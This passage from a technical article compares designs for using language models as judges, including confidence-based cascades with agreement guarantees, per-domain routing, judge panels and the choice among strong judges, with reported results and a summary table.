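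The guarantee holds even with a poor measure of confidence, but the system then leaves more items unjudged. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4's confidence in its verdicts differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced this to about 10 points by running the judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities. The extra runs make each judge more expensive to use.

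With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the cascade judged 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random runs, as guaranteed. GPT-4 judged every item and never met the target. On chatbot conversations, the cascade judged 79.1% of the items with more than 80% agreement, and the two cheaper models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, decided 88.1% of those.

The guarantee covers the judged items as a whole. If three quarters of them were about law and the rest about medicine, agreement could be 95% in law and 75% in medicine and still average 90%. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for each domain has to set a separate threshold for each, using labels from that domain. The guarantee also requires new items to resemble the labelled ones. People still have to grade the items left unjudged, which were 44% of the summaries.

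A cascade suits tasks where the same order of judges, from cheap to strong, works for every item. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a simpler cascade without a guarantee had slightly lower error than the routed plan on MATH-500 at about the same cost. On LLMBar, the cascade used fewer calls than the routed plan (2.52 against 3.46) but had higher error (0.211 against 0.188).

### Choosing among strong judges

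The choice of judge may matter less when all the candidates are strong. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave judges two correct solutions to the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model. It used the verdicts to predict how well new models would do on harder problems in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each domain and half-year, it tried the three most capable earlier models as judges and kept the one that best predicted the abilities of models already measured. This is routing by measured judging performance, in a task where the true answer was available later.

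Switching among the three candidate judges changed the predictions' squared error by a median of 0.30. The researchers consider this small, because the typical gap between comparing solutions in pairs and scoring them one at a time was 0.78. But the pairwise method's average error was only 0.26, so the choice of judge could still matter in a particular domain. Averaging all three judges' predictions was mostly no better than using the selected judge alone, though it reduced the error in two difficult periods for mathematics, from 1.61 to 0.58 and from 3.97 to 2.75.

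The study's lists of selected judges can also be used to test choosing a judge by its ability in the domain. Across 14 combinations of domain and period, the most capable of the three candidates was also the best judge seven times when judges compared pairs, and twice when they scored single solutions. That is nine out of 28, about what picking one of the three at random would achieve. The evidence is rough, because each choice rested on only seven or eight models, and guessing a model's ability is different from judging the quality of an answer.

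### Matching the design to the evaluation

The table sets out the conditions that favour each design.

| Design | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | One judge leads or nearly ties in every domain, or the labelled set is too small to show otherwise | Arena100K and SummEval, where the procedure of Zhu and colleagues kept one judge |
| One judge per domain | Different judges clearly lead in domains that a router can recognise, and the budget allows one call per item | Mathematics on RewardBench 2 |
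| Small fixed panel | A few judges are similarly accurate and make different mistakes | The three small models of Verga and colleagues, and probably the pair on LLMBar |
| Small panel with routed specialists | A specialist lowers the error on a recognisable slice, and the same route recurs when the labelled set changes | JailbreakBench, though its routes were unstable |
| Every judge, with fitted weights | Calls are cheap, labels are plentiful, and the evaluator needs probabilities as well as verdicts | Nine of the ten settings of Zhu and colleagues |
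| Cascade that can leave items unjudged | A cheap judge can handle many items, its confidence is informative, and people can grade the rest | Summaries and chatbot conversations in the tests by Jung and colleagues |
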